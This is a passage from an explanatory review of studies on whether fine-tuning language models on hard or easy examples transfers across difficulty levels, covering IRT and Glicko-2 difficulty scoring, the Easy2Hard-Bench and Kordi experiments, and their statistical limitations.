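This is the slope of a line fitted through the pairs, with b on the horizontal axis and a on the vertical. If every easy-question probability dropped by ten points, the slope would stay the same. In the invented example, each question is either solved or not, so the slope is the success rate on easy questions whose partner the model solved, minus the success rate on the other easy questions. That difference grew from 20 points (90 − 70) to 32 points (95 − 63) while the model got worse.

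Consistency and accuracy are also only loosely related in real models. In mathematics, ChatGLM3-6B solved 16.7% of the hard questions and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat solved 34.7%, yet their consistency scores were 83.9% and 83.6%. Yang and colleagues calculate that memorising the answer to a hard question lowers a model's consistency score on average, even though it raises hard accuracy, because that question's easy partner then gets more weight in the score and the model may not be able to solve it.

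Training on hard GSM8K problems probably did not badly damage Llama3-8B's performance on easier problems of the same type, and the rise in consistency may well reflect real improvement. But that improvement could come from the amount of worked mathematics in the training data rather than its difficulty. Problems with more reasoning steps have longer solutions, so 2,500 hard problems contain more worked mathematics than 2,500 easy ones.

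### Hard examples in terminology translation

*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* shows the gain from hard data more clearly, because its translation experiment varied only the share of hard examples. The task is to translate a text using the exact terms in a glossary. The researchers first had an earlier version of their model translate each example without the glossary. They counted an example as hard if the model missed at least one required term, and easy otherwise.

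By this definition, a model can get an easy example right without looking at the glossary, so easy examples do little to teach it to follow one. A hard example needn't be difficult the way an exam question is. It can also include many terms the model already knows, so even the all-hard training set contained some easy material.

The terminology data made up 76,000 examples in each run, alongside a fixed set of other translation tasks.

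| Share of hard examples | Term accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7% |
| 25% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% |
| Random sample (about 52%) | 88.5% |
| 75% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 89.9% |

Most of the benefit came from the first quarter of hard examples, and the later differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them. The sizes of the easy and hard pools imply that the random sample was about 52% hard, yet it scored 2.2 points higher than the mixture that was exactly half hard. Hard examples alone beat the random sample by only 1.3 points. That difference has a p-value of 0.003, which accounts for the choice of test sentences but not for how much scores vary between training runs on the same mixture.

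The test set was a 2025 benchmark with 1,589 term occurrences, in translations from English into German, Spanish and Russian. The model trained on hard examples got about 178 more terms right than the one trained on easy examples, but the study doesn't break the results down by difficulty. All 178 could be terms that a model would miss without a glossary, so the gain is not evidence of hard-to-easy transfer. Easy terms would leave little room for improvement, since the earlier model already translated them correctly without help. The experiment does show transfer between languages. None of the three test directions was in the terminology training data, and the largest gain, 15.7 points, was in Russian, which didn't appear in that data at all.

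*Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports that reinforcement learning with GRPO also produced its largest gains from the hardest examples. An overall gain in that setting would need the same check against easy questions.

### Logic puzzles of different sizes

A direct test of hard-to-easy transfer needs separate scores on easier questions, ideally alongside the untuned model's scores. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports both. It uses knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out whether each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies.

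Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "we are both knights". If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her claim that Ben is a knave would be true, which is a contradiction. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. The number of possible answers grows from four with two characters to 256 with eight. A model's answer counts as correct only if it identifies every character correctly.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles of one size at a time, from two to eight characters, and tested them on every size. Training on any size generally improved accuracy on both smaller and larger puzzles, relative to the untuned model. In a larger run, GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-character puzzles solved about 90% of puzzles with four or five characters. When trained only on answers, without worked reasoning, it solved 52% of the eight-character puzzles, up from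 almost none before training.

The smallest puzzles were an exception. After training on worked solutions to eight-character puzzles, GPT-4o-mini sometimes responded to a two-character puzzle by listing assumptions and contradictions in a loop, never reaching a conclusion. The gap between training and test data was largest here, and it seems to have disrupted how the model wrote out its reasoning. A model trained on hard puzzles can therefore do poorly on easy ones even when it can easily handle the logic.

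Wrong answers in the hard training data can also damage performance on easier questions. Training GPT-4o-mini on five-character puzzles with only wrong answers didn't improve it, and hurt its performance on other sizes, particularly puzzles with two to four characters. When at most half the answers were wrong, the model could still improve across sizes. Labellers make more mistakes on hard questions, so this is a practical risk of training only on them, and experiments with clean labels can't detect it.

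The puzzles are a favourable case for transfer in both directions because one method solves every size, and large puzzles give practice in the same deductions as small ones. College physics questions don't necessarily give practice in third-grade science.

### Facts that the model knows well or badly

There is much less room for transfer between facts, since learning one seldom reveals another. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted questions about places by how often the pretrained model completed the fact correctly across many wordings of the prompt. Easy facts are those the model already completed reliably, and hard facts are those it almost never got right.

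They then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 1,920 facts from a single tier and tested them on all five. The table shows the transfer matrix for the 8-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in percent and tiers labelled by the pretrained model's success rate.

| Training facts | Test: over 75% | Test: 50–75% | Test: 25–50% | Test: up to 25% | Test: 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75% (easiest) | 93.2 | 83.3 | 68.3 | 24.3 | 0.6 |
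| 50–75% | 91.7 | 85.9 | 70.3 | 27.2 | 0.6 |
| 25–50% | 90.7 | 84.0 | 75.6 | 36.6 | 0.8 |
| Up to 25% | 84.2 | 74.2 | 63.9 | 40.1 | 1.0 |
| 0% (hardest) | 83.5 | 71.1 | 55.0 | 16.1 | 1.8 |

Training on unknown facts instead of the best-known ones lowered accuracy on the best-known facts from 93.2% to 83.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 72.1%. Training on moderately hard facts, which the 8-billion-parameter model knew 25–50% of the time, lowered its accuracy on the best-known facts by only 2.5 points and gave the highest average accuracy across the five tiers.

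The matrix has no row for the untuned model, so a lower score could mean a smaller improvement rather than damage. The best-known tier includes only facts that the pretrained model completed more than 75% of the time, which gives a rough baseline. The smaller model's 83.5% may therefore be no worse than its score before training. The larger model's 72.1% probably is worse, although the prompts in the two measurements were not identical.

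Transfer was somewhat better from hard to easy than from easy to hard, at least when the hard facts were not completely unknown. A model trained on the "up to 25%" tier scored 9 points lower on the best-known facts than a model trained on those facts. The model trained on the best-known facts scored 16 points lower on the "up to 25%" tier than the model trained on that tier.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports a similar loss from long training on facts a model knows poorly. Accuracy improved modestly on weakly known and unknown facts but fell substantially on facts the model knew well.

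At least some of this loss seems to be reversible. Ye and colleagues found that, when training sets were large, fine-tuning on poorly known facts moved the model's token probabilities especially far from those of the pretrained model. Resetting many of the most-changed parameters to their original values improved accuracy by more than 10% in some cases. Such a large gain would be unlikely if training had erased the facts from the rest of the network.

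Hard-only supervised training has also reduced accuracy on some image tasks. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, fine-tuning the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on hard ImageNet images raised its accuracy on ImageNet by 7.08% but lowered it by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Fine-tuning on medium-difficulty images improved ImageNet accuracy without that drop. ImageNet-R differs from ImageNet in style and is not an easier version of it, so this is only indirect evidence about easy questions. More directly, Kordi and colleagues found that models trained on the hardest bins of BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, did worse on easy questions than before fine-tuning.

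## The 2024 study with seven difficulty bins

Ding and colleagues wanted a finer scale than two or three difficulty tiers. They built Easy2Hard-Bench, a collection of six datasets in which every problem has a numerical difficulty score, and used three of them to compare models trained on seven difficulty bins. To their knowledge, nobody had measured transfer in language models across such a wide and continuous range of difficulty before.

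### Six datasets and two scoring methods

| Dataset | Problems | Whose attempts | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 3,975 | Students in US contests | IRT |
| Codeforces (programming) | 7,663 | Online contestants | Glicko-2 |
| Lichess (chess puzzles) | 76,763 | Online players | Glicko-2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Language models | IRT |
| ARC | 1,172 | Language models | IRT |
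| Winogrande (commonsense reasoning) | 1,267 | Language models | IRT |

The choice of method depended on whether the test-takers' ability changes. IRT treats ability as fixed, which is reasonable for a student sitting one exam or a language model that has finished training. Codeforces and Lichess users get better with practice, so measuring their ability requires a rating system that tracks it over time.

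The language-model attempts came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with question-by-question results for more than 5,000 models. For competition mathematics, the researchers had only the percentage of students who solved each problem. In the 2019 AMC 8 contest, for example, 80.5% of 94,687 students answered the first question correctly. Percentages from different contests aren't comparable, because the students who enter the hardest contests are much stronger. To put all the problems on one scale, Ding and colleagues assumed that the entrants to a given contest are equally able every year, and used an online community's 1-to-10 ratings of the contests as a reference. A problem's score therefore probably depends a good deal on which contest it came from.

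### What the guessing parameter does

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the Rasch model with a guessing parameter, c, which sets the minimum probability of a correct answer. This minimum is about 0.2 for five answer choices and 0.5 for two.

The extra parameter, c, changes the estimated difficulty of hard questions most. Suppose 30% of students with ability 0 solve a question with five choices. The Rasch model gives it a difficulty of 0.85. With c = 0.2, the difficulty rises to 1.95, because only 10 of those 30 percentage points are above the guessing rate. For a question that 80% of the same students solve, the difficulty rises only from −1.39 to −1.10.

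If every question had the same c, the correction would stretch the scale without changing the order of the questions. It can change the order in the competition set, which mixes multiple-choice contests with contests where students write their own answers. The correction also suits the models' test format, because the researchers removed the answer choices from the AMC problems, so a model has to produce the answer itself.

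### Glicko-2 ratings for code and chess

Glicko-2 is a refinement of the Elo system for rating chess players. Ding and colleagues treat each attempt at a problem as a game between the person and the problem. A failed attempt counts as a win for the problem, and the problem's rating after many games is the measure of its difficulty.

For each game, the system first calculates the expected result from the two ratings:

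expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−g × (own rating − opponent's rating)))

This is the Rasch curve with one addition, g, which shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the opponent's rating becomes less certain. A player two units above a well-measured opponent has an expected score of 0.88. If the uncertainty in the opponent's rating is also two units, the expected score falls to 0.79.

The system then moves each rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. Suppose a strong programmer with a 0.88 chance of solving a problem fails. The problem had an expected score of 0.12 and scored 1, so its rating rises by 0.88 times a step size. If a weak programmer with a 0.12 chance fails, the rise is 0.12 times that step size, about a seventh as much. Ratings based on few games move further, and a volatility term lets the ratings of erratic players change faster.

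Lichess already rates its puzzles this way, so the researchers only rescaled its ratings. For Codeforces, they calculated ratings from submission records and contestants' rating histories. All six sets of scores run from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.5 in chess is not comparable to 0.5 in mathematics.

### The check against human rankings

Questions that are hard for a language model might not be hard for a person, so the researchers checked the three datasets whose difficulty scores came from leaderboard results. They showed university students pairs of questions and asked which one a high-school graduate would be less likely to answer correctly. The students didn't have to solve the questions. Fifty students took part, and five judged each of the 100 pairs per dataset.

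The majority vote agreed with the IRT scores on 94% of GSM8K pairs, 74% of ARC pairs and 73% of Winogrande pairs, where chance would give 50%. Several students commented that the ARC and Winogrande questions were hard to compare, and Ding and colleagues suggest that difficulty is vaguer in those subjects.

These rates somewhat overstate how well the IRT scores agree with human judgments. The researchers chose pairs whose average accuracy on the leaderboard differed by more than 10 points, and left out any pair whose IRT scores were closer together than the larger of their two uncertainties. They had also searched for a subset of leaderboard models whose difficulty ranking came as close as possible to the human one, so agreement with people was partly built into the scores before the check.

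GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers tested as a substitute for human judges, agreed with the students on 92% of GSM8K pairs, 83% of ARC pairs and 77% of Winogrande pairs. Its agreement on ARC and Winogrande was slightly higher than that of the IRT scores, although the comparisons excluded different pairs. This seems inconsistent with the researchers' conclusion that IRT matches human judgement better than GPT-4 does.

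Human and IRT estimates of difficulty agreed less on ARC and Winogrande, but the transfer experiment used neither dataset, so this doesn't affect it. Of the experiment's three datasets, only GSM8K takes its difficulty scores from language models, and the human and IRT estimates agreed best on GSM8K.

Even so, the difficulty scores of individual GSM8K problems are quite uncertain. One problem at about the 70th percentile of difficulty has a score of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.23, and another at about the 90th percentile has a score of 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.33. With seven bins, these problems would fall two bins apart, but their true order could easily be the reverse. Misplaced problems make neighbouring bins more alike, so they are more likely to hide an effect of difficulty than to create one.

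### Seven bins and a random subset

For competition mathematics, GSM8K and chess, Ding and colleagues sorted the training problems by score and divided them into seven bins. They also drew a random subset of the same size from all difficulties. The competition set had only 1,000 training problems but 2,975 test problems, so they swapped the two, which gave about 372 problems per bin. GSM8K gave 120 per bin after they set aside 359 problems for testing.

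The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each bin and another on the random subset. For mathematics, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through Microsoft's Azure service, with three passes over the data. For chess, they used a version of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, that another group had trained on a million Lichess games. It represents each move as three tokens, for the piece, its starting square and its destination. A prediction counted as correct only if all three tokens matched the best move.

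The researchers then tested every model on the whole test set, which gave each model a curve of accuracy against test difficulty. They subtracted the curve of the model trained on random difficulties from each of the seven bin-trained models' curves. If the model trained on the hardest bin solved 65% of the test problems at some difficulty and the random-trained model solved 70%, the hardest bin's margin at that difficulty would be −5 points.

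A random set of 120 GSM8K problems contains about 17 from each seventh of the difficulty range, while all 120 problems in a bin come from one seventh. When training and test difficulty match, a positive margin means that the extra problems at that level helped more than variety did.

Finally, the researchers turned the seven rows of margins into a contour plot, with training difficulty on one axis and test difficulty on the other. They used a standard interpolation method that fits a smooth surface exactly through the measured values, so it keeps all the noise in them. Everything between the seven training levels is an estimate, even though the surface looks continuous.

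### Gains close to the training difficulty

On all three datasets, the plots show what Ding and colleagues call a "generalization ridge" along the diagonal. Models gained most over the random-trained model on test problems about as hard as their training problems.

On GSM8K, training on harder problems brought less benefit, even on test problems of matching difficulty. The researchers see this as agreeing with Hase and colleagues. It does fit that paper's general conclusion that easy data gives good results for its cost, but it fits less well with the paper's finding that hard GSM8K examples helped more than easy ones on hard GSM8K problems.

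On both mathematics datasets, models trained on the harder bins did much worse than the random-trained model. All the other bins are easier than the hardest one, so a model trained on the hardest bin and tested on any other can only show hard-to-easy transfer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, hard mathematics problems were therefore a poor substitute for a mixture when the test problems were easier. Easy training problems did not have the same general disadvantage, so to the extent that the results favour one direction, they favour easy-to-hard transfer.

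In chess, the benefit of training at one difficulty extended further up and down the scale. Ding and colleagues suggest that large language models have trouble generalising from supervised fine-tuning on complex real-world problems, and that the trouble grows with difficulty. But the chess experiment differed in subject, model size, pretraining and answer format all at once. The chess model had also been trained on a million games in the same notation as the test. It had already learned to predict ordinary players' moves, so fine-tuning may only have needed to shift its predictions towards the best move, which puzzles of any difficulty could do.

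The puzzles may also have been unusually alike, because the researchers kept only those with a one-move answer. Burns and colleagues, using different models, found that training on easy puzzles did not improve performance on hard ones compared with the untuned model, so chess puzzles do not always show wide transfer.

### Worse than a mixture, but perhaps better than no training

A model with a negative margin scored below the one trained on the mixture, but it may still have improved on its own score from before training. Ding and colleagues don't report how GPT-3.5 Turbo scored on these test problems before fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether training on hard problems helped or hurt it, including on easy problems. The results do show which training set to choose when a mixed one is available. Kordi and colleagues' larger follow-up, which uses ten bins, measures gains over the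 untuned model instead.

### How much weight the results can bear

On their conference poster, Ding and colleagues call the transfer findings a "preliminary observation", which seems right. They report the margins only as coloured maps, without error bars. The main text describes one random-trained model per dataset, while the appendix describes averaging the results of two training runs. Either way, the baseline comes from very few runs, and they describe only one run for each bin.

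The baseline score could be too high or too low by chance, which would affect some conclusions more than others. At each test difficulty, all seven margins subtract the same baseline score, so it cancels out when two training bins are compared on the same test problems. The finding that matching difficulty works best can therefore hold despite a bad baseline, if it is based on such comparisons. A bad baseline could invalidate the finding that hard-trained models fall below the mixture. It could also distort a comparison of easy-to-hard with hard-to-easy transfer, which involves different test problems with different baseline scores.

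The test sets were small as well. A seventh of the GSM8K test set is about 51 problems, so each problem is worth 2 points, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% would typically score 5 or 6 points above or below that by chance. The competition set has about 143 problems per seventh, which still leaves an uncertainty of around 4 points for a model that solves half of them. A broad pattern that recurs on three datasets is therefore more believable than the exact height or width of any ridge.

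In competition mathematics, difficulty may also be confounded with the source contest. The example problems from AMC 10 and AMC 12 have difficulty scores of 0.13 and 0.26, while those from the two Harvard-MIT tournaments have scores of 0.59 and 0.78. If that pattern is typical, the bins separate problems by contest as well as by difficulty. A model trained on one bin is then also trained on the style and common topics of particular contests, which could account for some of the ridge.

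Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights or pretraining data. The contest problems and their solutions had been on public websites for years, so the pretraining data may have included some of them. Memorised answers would raise the scores of all eight models and limit how much those scores could differ.

The researchers also list the lack of chain-of-thought methods in their evaluation as a limitation. This is a little unclear, because their prompt for benchmarking other models on competition problems does ask for a step-by-step solution. The training solutions may matter more, since those in the competition set average only 31 tokens, which is too short for much worked reasoning. If the models trained on solutions like these, the hard bins may have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer difficult problems with hardly any working, and this habit could lower its scores on easier problems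 too.

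## The 2025 study with ten difficulty bins

Kordi and colleagues at Brown University used newer models than Ding and colleagues, and more of them. They fine-tuned seven models on ten difficulty bins, one bin at a time, and compared each fine-tuned model with the zero-shot baseline on every other bin. They released the study in November 2025 and published a peer-reviewed version at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026.

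Kordi and colleagues found that transfer was limited in both directions and faded as the gap between training and test difficulty grew. They conclude that neither easy nor hard data gives consistent improvements across the full range of difficulty. This seems sound for the kind of fine-tuning they used, but several features of the design make it hard to tell how much of the weak transfer comes from difficulty itself.

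### From leaderboard results to bins

The difficulty scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which also supplied some of the scores for Easy2Hard-Bench. For each dataset, the researchers fitted a Rasch model to the right and wrong answers of more than 4,000 models. They then sorted the questions by difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins, numbered from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest).

The main results cover ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, MATH, BBH and MuSR. MuSR consists of long stories, such as murder mysteries of about 1,000 words, with questions that require combining clues. Each bin holds about 76 questions in MuSR, 117 in ARC and 1,203 in MMLU-Pro.

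These bins are small because the leaderboard has results only for benchmark test questions, so the training questions had to come from the test sets too. GSM8K has about 8,500 problems, but its test set has only 1,319, or about 132 per bin. Taking training and test questions from the same source helps, because a change of dataset can't be mistaken for a change of difficulty.

Kordi and colleagues also ran the experiment on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and GPQA-Extended, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each has fewer than 550 questions, or fewer than 55 per bin. The models showed no meaningful learning on either task, so the researchers left both out of the main results. That was reasonable, but MuSR has only 76 questions per bin. If 55 are too few for a model to learn from, 76 may be too few as well, and the MuSR results would then reveal little about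 transfer.

### A Rasch ranking is a ranking by average accuracy

If every model attempted every question, the Rasch model puts the questions in the same order as the share of models that answered correctly.

This follows from the condition that the best-fitting difficulty of each question must satisfy:

number of models correct = sum over models of 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The right-hand side falls steadily as difficulty rises. If the same models, with the same abilities, answer every question, the right-hand side is the same curve for every question. A question that more models solved must therefore have a lower difficulty.

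Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1. A question that two of them solve gets a difficulty of about −0.80, and a question that only one solves gets about 0.80, even if that one is the weakest.

If the Rasch model is true, the number of correct answers to a question is a sufficient statistic for its difficulty, meaning that the rest of the record adds no information about that difficulty. The same holds for a test-taker's ability. *Ordering Individuals with Sum Scores*, a paper in *Psychometrika*, points out that models with this property are restrictive, and that less restrictive models can rank people in a different order than their number of correct answers would.

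The equivalence can fail when data is missing. If only strong models attempt a question, its percentage correct will make it look easier than it is, but the Rasch model can adjust for their ability. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) argues that simple averages fail when results are sparse and items differ greatly in difficulty. In its tests across four fields, including clinical trials and cybersecurity, IRT recovered the true order of difficulty every time. But the leaderboard normally runs each model on a whole test set, so IRT's advantage should hardly matter here.

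Sorting questions by average accuracy would therefore have produced practically the same Kordi bins. The study's measure differs from those in most earlier transfer studies mainly because it uses results from thousands of models, and the IRT fitting adds little to that difference. The study is also easier to repeat, because anyone with the leaderboard records can rebuild the bins by using average accuracy, without special software.

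### Why the simplest model was a sensible choice

Kordi and colleagues rejected more elaborate IRT models because the extra parameters allow more than one explanation for the same failures. The four-parameter model, for example, gives each question its own maximum chance of success. If no language model solved a question, the fit can set that maximum near zero, and then almost any difficulty is consistent with the results. This would explain why such questions ended up in bins 4 and 5.

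*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gives some independent support for relying on difficulty alone. It fitted IRT models to results on the same questions in different languages. Difficulty estimates were fairly consistent, but estimates of discrimination, which is how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, were much less stable.

The Rasch model has no guessing parameter, which is a drawback for BBH because the benchmark mixes tasks with different answer formats. One question in BBH's easiest bin asks for the value of "(not True) and True and False", which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Guessing works less often on questions with many options, so the Rasch model will tend to place two-answer questions in the easier bins, and the BBH bins may partly reflect answer format.

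### How stable the ranking is

In the study's revised version, the researchers refitted the Rasch model on random subsets of 25%, 50% and 75% of the leaderboard models. The rank correlation with the original order was between 0.998 and 1.000 on every dataset. This is about what one would expect, since the Rasch order is equivalent to ordering by average accuracy. Even a quarter of the 4,000 models is enough to estimate a percentage with a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

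The test shows that the researchers had more than enough models, but not that the same questions would be hard for a different kind of model, because each random subset has roughly the same mix of models as the whole. A check with two Qwen3 models, which were not part of the calibration, gives better evidence on this. Both scored lower on the harder bins, so the ranking still separates easy questions from hard ones for at least one newer family.

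Changing the language changes the difficulty ranking far more than removing models does. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, the average rank correlation in difficulty between pairs of languages was 0.48 on MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school math problems, and 0.47 on MMLU. Those figures come from a two-parameter model, and the simpler model did modestly better. Some of the difference between languages may be noise, but a question's rank evidently depends on more than its subject matter.

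The Kordi study uses only English datasets, and the researchers caution that their conclusions may not extend to other languages. The gains from training can transfer between languages more easily than the rankings do. For instance, in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, on-policy distillation on English math problems also raised accuracy on Chinese ones.

### Little agreement with human measures

Kordi and colleagues compared the Rasch scores with several human measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings, Bloom's taxonomy and Depth of Knowledge, a four-level scale from simple recall to extended thinking. They also used properties of the text, such as its length. These are the correlations they single out:

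| Dataset | Measure | Rank correlation with Rasch difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Answer length | −0.13 |
| IFEval | Answer length | −0.14 |
| GPQA-Extended | Answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 |

Most of the other correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. At each level of human difficulty, the questions were spread almost evenly over the ten bins.

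One question that MMLU-Pro labels as high-school level asks how many people a pollster must survey to estimate vote shares to within 2.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, so the answer is 1,537, but 1,536 is also among the ten options. This question is in the hardest bin, and Llama3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mixtral 8x7B all got it wrong.

Conversely, GPQA-Extended's easiest bin includes a postgraduate question about a coating technique called High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering. The correct option mentions "short, intense plasma pulses", so a model could match it to the word "impulse" without knowing any of the physics.

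Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a question hard for a model differs from what makes it hard for a person. The two examples suggest that some of the disagreement arises because school grade describes the subject matter, while the Rasch score also reflects traps and giveaways in the answer options. Those traps may catch people as well, since a good student might well fall for 1,536 too.

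The choice of questions probably also lowers the correlations. The MATH problems are all from level 5, and the ARC questions are all from its Challenge set, so neither covers the full range of human difficulty. Correlations are usually weaker within a narrow range than across a wide one. There can also be a clear average trend, like the one Hase and colleagues found for Llama-2-70b, even when the correlation across individual questions is weak.

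Wrong answer keys could also make questions look hard, since a model that answers correctly would be marked wrong. In the revised version, the researchers reviewed samples from the hardest bins by hand and found no sign of systematic mislabelling. In the hardest GSM8K bin, they found five mislabelled problems, less than 4% of the bin. These are too few to explain why models do badly there, though they would lower a perfect model's score by almost 4 points.

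### Training on one bin at a time

All seven models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow requests. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The other three were two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion.

With five passes over each bin and batches of eight questions, training on a MuSR bin updates the model's weights about 50 times, while training on an MMLU-Pro bin updates them about 750 times. Differences between datasets may therefore reflect the amount of training as well as the subject. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, the best training difficulty depends on the number of examples.

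The researchers later reported that the training loss converged in all the bins and that final training accuracy averaged 0.84 across models and datasets. This makes a general failure of training unlikely. But the models could have learned little on some datasets despite this average, and a model that answered most of its training questions correctly before fine-tuning would have high accuracy without learning much.

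### Results on the six datasets

Kordi and colleagues present each transfer matrix as a heatmap of changes from the zero-shot baseline. Their main discussion concerns the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B.

MMLU-Pro gives the clearest evidence of weak easy-to-hard transfer. After training on the easiest bin, the model did well on neighbouring easy bins, but its performance fell quickly from bin 5 upwards. MMLU-Pro also has by far the largest bins of any dataset in the study, so noise is less likely to explain the pattern. By contrast, Hase and colleagues' more favourable result on the original MMLU had a very wide margin of error.

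Hard-to-easy transfer failed most clearly on BBH, where models trained on the hardest bins did worse on easy questions than before training. The losses appeared throughout the hard-to-easy side of the heatmap. For developers who train only on hard material, this is more worrying than a lack of improvement, because the models lost abilities they already had.

On ARC, training made almost no difference in either direction. Qwen2.5 14B and the other models had probably already been trained on plenty of school science, so a hundred or so more questions may have added little. The result is weak evidence about difficulty, since it isn't clear that training on questions of the right difficulty would have helped either.

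GSM8K was the most favourable dataset, with moderate transfer in the Qwen2.5 models. The Llama models showed no transfer from most bins. This difference doesn't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that the patterns come from the data rather than the model, since both families had the same questions and bins.

The researchers show the MATH and MuSR results in the heatmaps but do not discuss them separately. Overall, they report the largest gains close to the diagonal, where training and test difficulty were similar. Further away, accuracy declined and eventually fell below the zero-shot baseline in both directions. Liu and colleagues' theory predicts such a decline, because its error bound includes a term that grows as the training questions become less like the test questions.

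Kordi and colleagues found that training on harder examples often improved performance on hard questions but gave no benefit, or a loss, on easier ones. They do not report separate averages for easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy transfer, so the study has no overall figure for which direction works better. Transfer fails in opposite directions on MMLU-Pro and BBH, and ARC shows no clear difference between the two directions.

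### Why easy questions have more room to fall

Even with averages for the two directions, a fair comparison would be difficult, because a strong model's score has little room to rise on the easiest questions and little room to fall on the hardest.

In an invented example with four-option questions, a model scores 95% on the easiest bin and 10% on the hardest. Fine-tuning teaches the model nothing, and it only makes the model guess at random on one question in ten. The score falls to 88% on the easiest bin, because most of the answers replaced by guesses were right, and rises to 11.5% on the hardest, where most were wrong.

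This matters for the comparison because bin 0, the easiest, can only test hard-to-easy transfer, and bin 9, the hardest, can only test easy-to-hard transfer. Averaging each side of the heatmap would therefore give easy test questions more weight in the hard-to-easy average than in the easy-to-hard average. Random damage alone could then make hard-to-easy transfer look worse.

Comparing cells within a column avoids most of this problem. If training on bin 9 lowers the score on bin 2 but training on bin 3 doesn't, the difficulty of the training questions is a plausible cause, because both scores come from the same test questions. The BBH result would be especially convincing if the drop in score on easy questions grew steadily as the training bins got harder.

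Another possible cause of the BBH losses is that the bins contain different tasks. A model trained mostly on long puzzles with lettered options might get worse at simple true-or-false questions for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The obvious answer may also be wrong on the hardest questions, as with the pollster's 1,536. Training on many such questions could teach a model to avoid obvious answers, which would hurt it on easy questions. Kordi and colleagues did not test either explanation, but sorting the questions into bins within each task could do so.

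### One training run per cell

The researchers set every random seed to 42 and report no repeat runs with other seeds. A different seed would change the order of the training questions, which could plausibly change the scores by a few points because training lasts only 50 or 100 updates.

The small test bins also add uncertainty. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on a single bin has a standard error of about 4.6 points for ARC (117 questions), 5.7 for MuSR and 1.4 for MMLU-Pro.

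The changes in the heatmaps can be somewhat more precise than this, because the model answers the same questions before and after training. If fine-tuning switches only one answer in ten between right and wrong, the standard error of the change on an ARC bin is about 2.9 points. If it switches three in ten, the standard error is about 5.1 points. A gain or loss of 3 points in a single ARC cell could therefore easily be noise.

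Each heatmap has 90 filled cells, so about four would be more than two standard errors from zero even if training had no effect. These chance results can also cluster. All nine cells in a column use the same zero-shot score, so if that score is low by chance, the whole column looks like a success. Similarly, one poor training run makes a whole row look like a failure, because its nine cells come from the same trained model.

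The broad patterns are more reliable than the individual cells because they recur in several models. Kordi and colleagues report consistently limited transfer across 42 heatmaps, one for each combination of seven models and six datasets. This repetition partly compensates for the single seed, but not for anything the heatmaps have in common, such as the choice of questions in each bin.

They also expect the findings to hold for larger models, because the patterns were similar from 1 to 14 billion parameters. That is a considerable extrapolation, since many current models are probably much larger.

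### The missing same-difficulty score

The diagonals of the heatmaps are blank, so the study gives no scores for training and testing at the same difficulty. Those scores would show how much improvement was possible.

Suppose training on bin 2 raises accuracy on bin 8 by 1 point. If training on other bin 8 questions would have raised it by 10 points, transfer was poor. If that training would also have raised it by only 1 point, transfer was perfect and the training method was weak. Because the diagonal is blank, either could be true, and on ARC a weak training method seems at least as likely as poor transfer.

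Bins 7 and 9 should be fairly similar to bin 8, so the gains from training on them partly indicate how much bin 8 questions could have helped. The concentration of gains near the diagonal is therefore evidence that difficulty matters on the datasets where this pattern appears. Measuring the gain within a bin directly would have required splitting each bin, training on one half and testing on the other, which would have left only about 58 training questions per ARC bin.

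The study also has no mixed-difficulty baseline. Kordi and colleagues recommend training on a range of difficulties, but they leave mixtures of bins to future work. Their results show that a single bin is often a poor choice. A mixture might do better, as it often did for Ding and colleagues, but with so little training data it might give only small gains everywhere.

The study's recommendation to test models on a range of difficulties has firmer support, because a test with only hard questions would have missed the losses on easy BBH questions.

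### Rewritten solutions and short outputs

In the MATH experiment, Kordi and colleagues had a problem that was separate from difficulty. Every model scored significantly lower after fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions, or on the final answers alone, than it had before training. Instruction-tuned models already have their own way of working through mathematics problems, and imitating a textbook's terser style seems to have disrupted it.

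To deal with this, the researchers replaced the solutions with model-written ones. They sampled 16 responses to each problem from Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, then 32 more with three solved examples in the prompt. Any response with the right final answer could replace the original solution. This gave two versions of the training set, one in the style of each model family.

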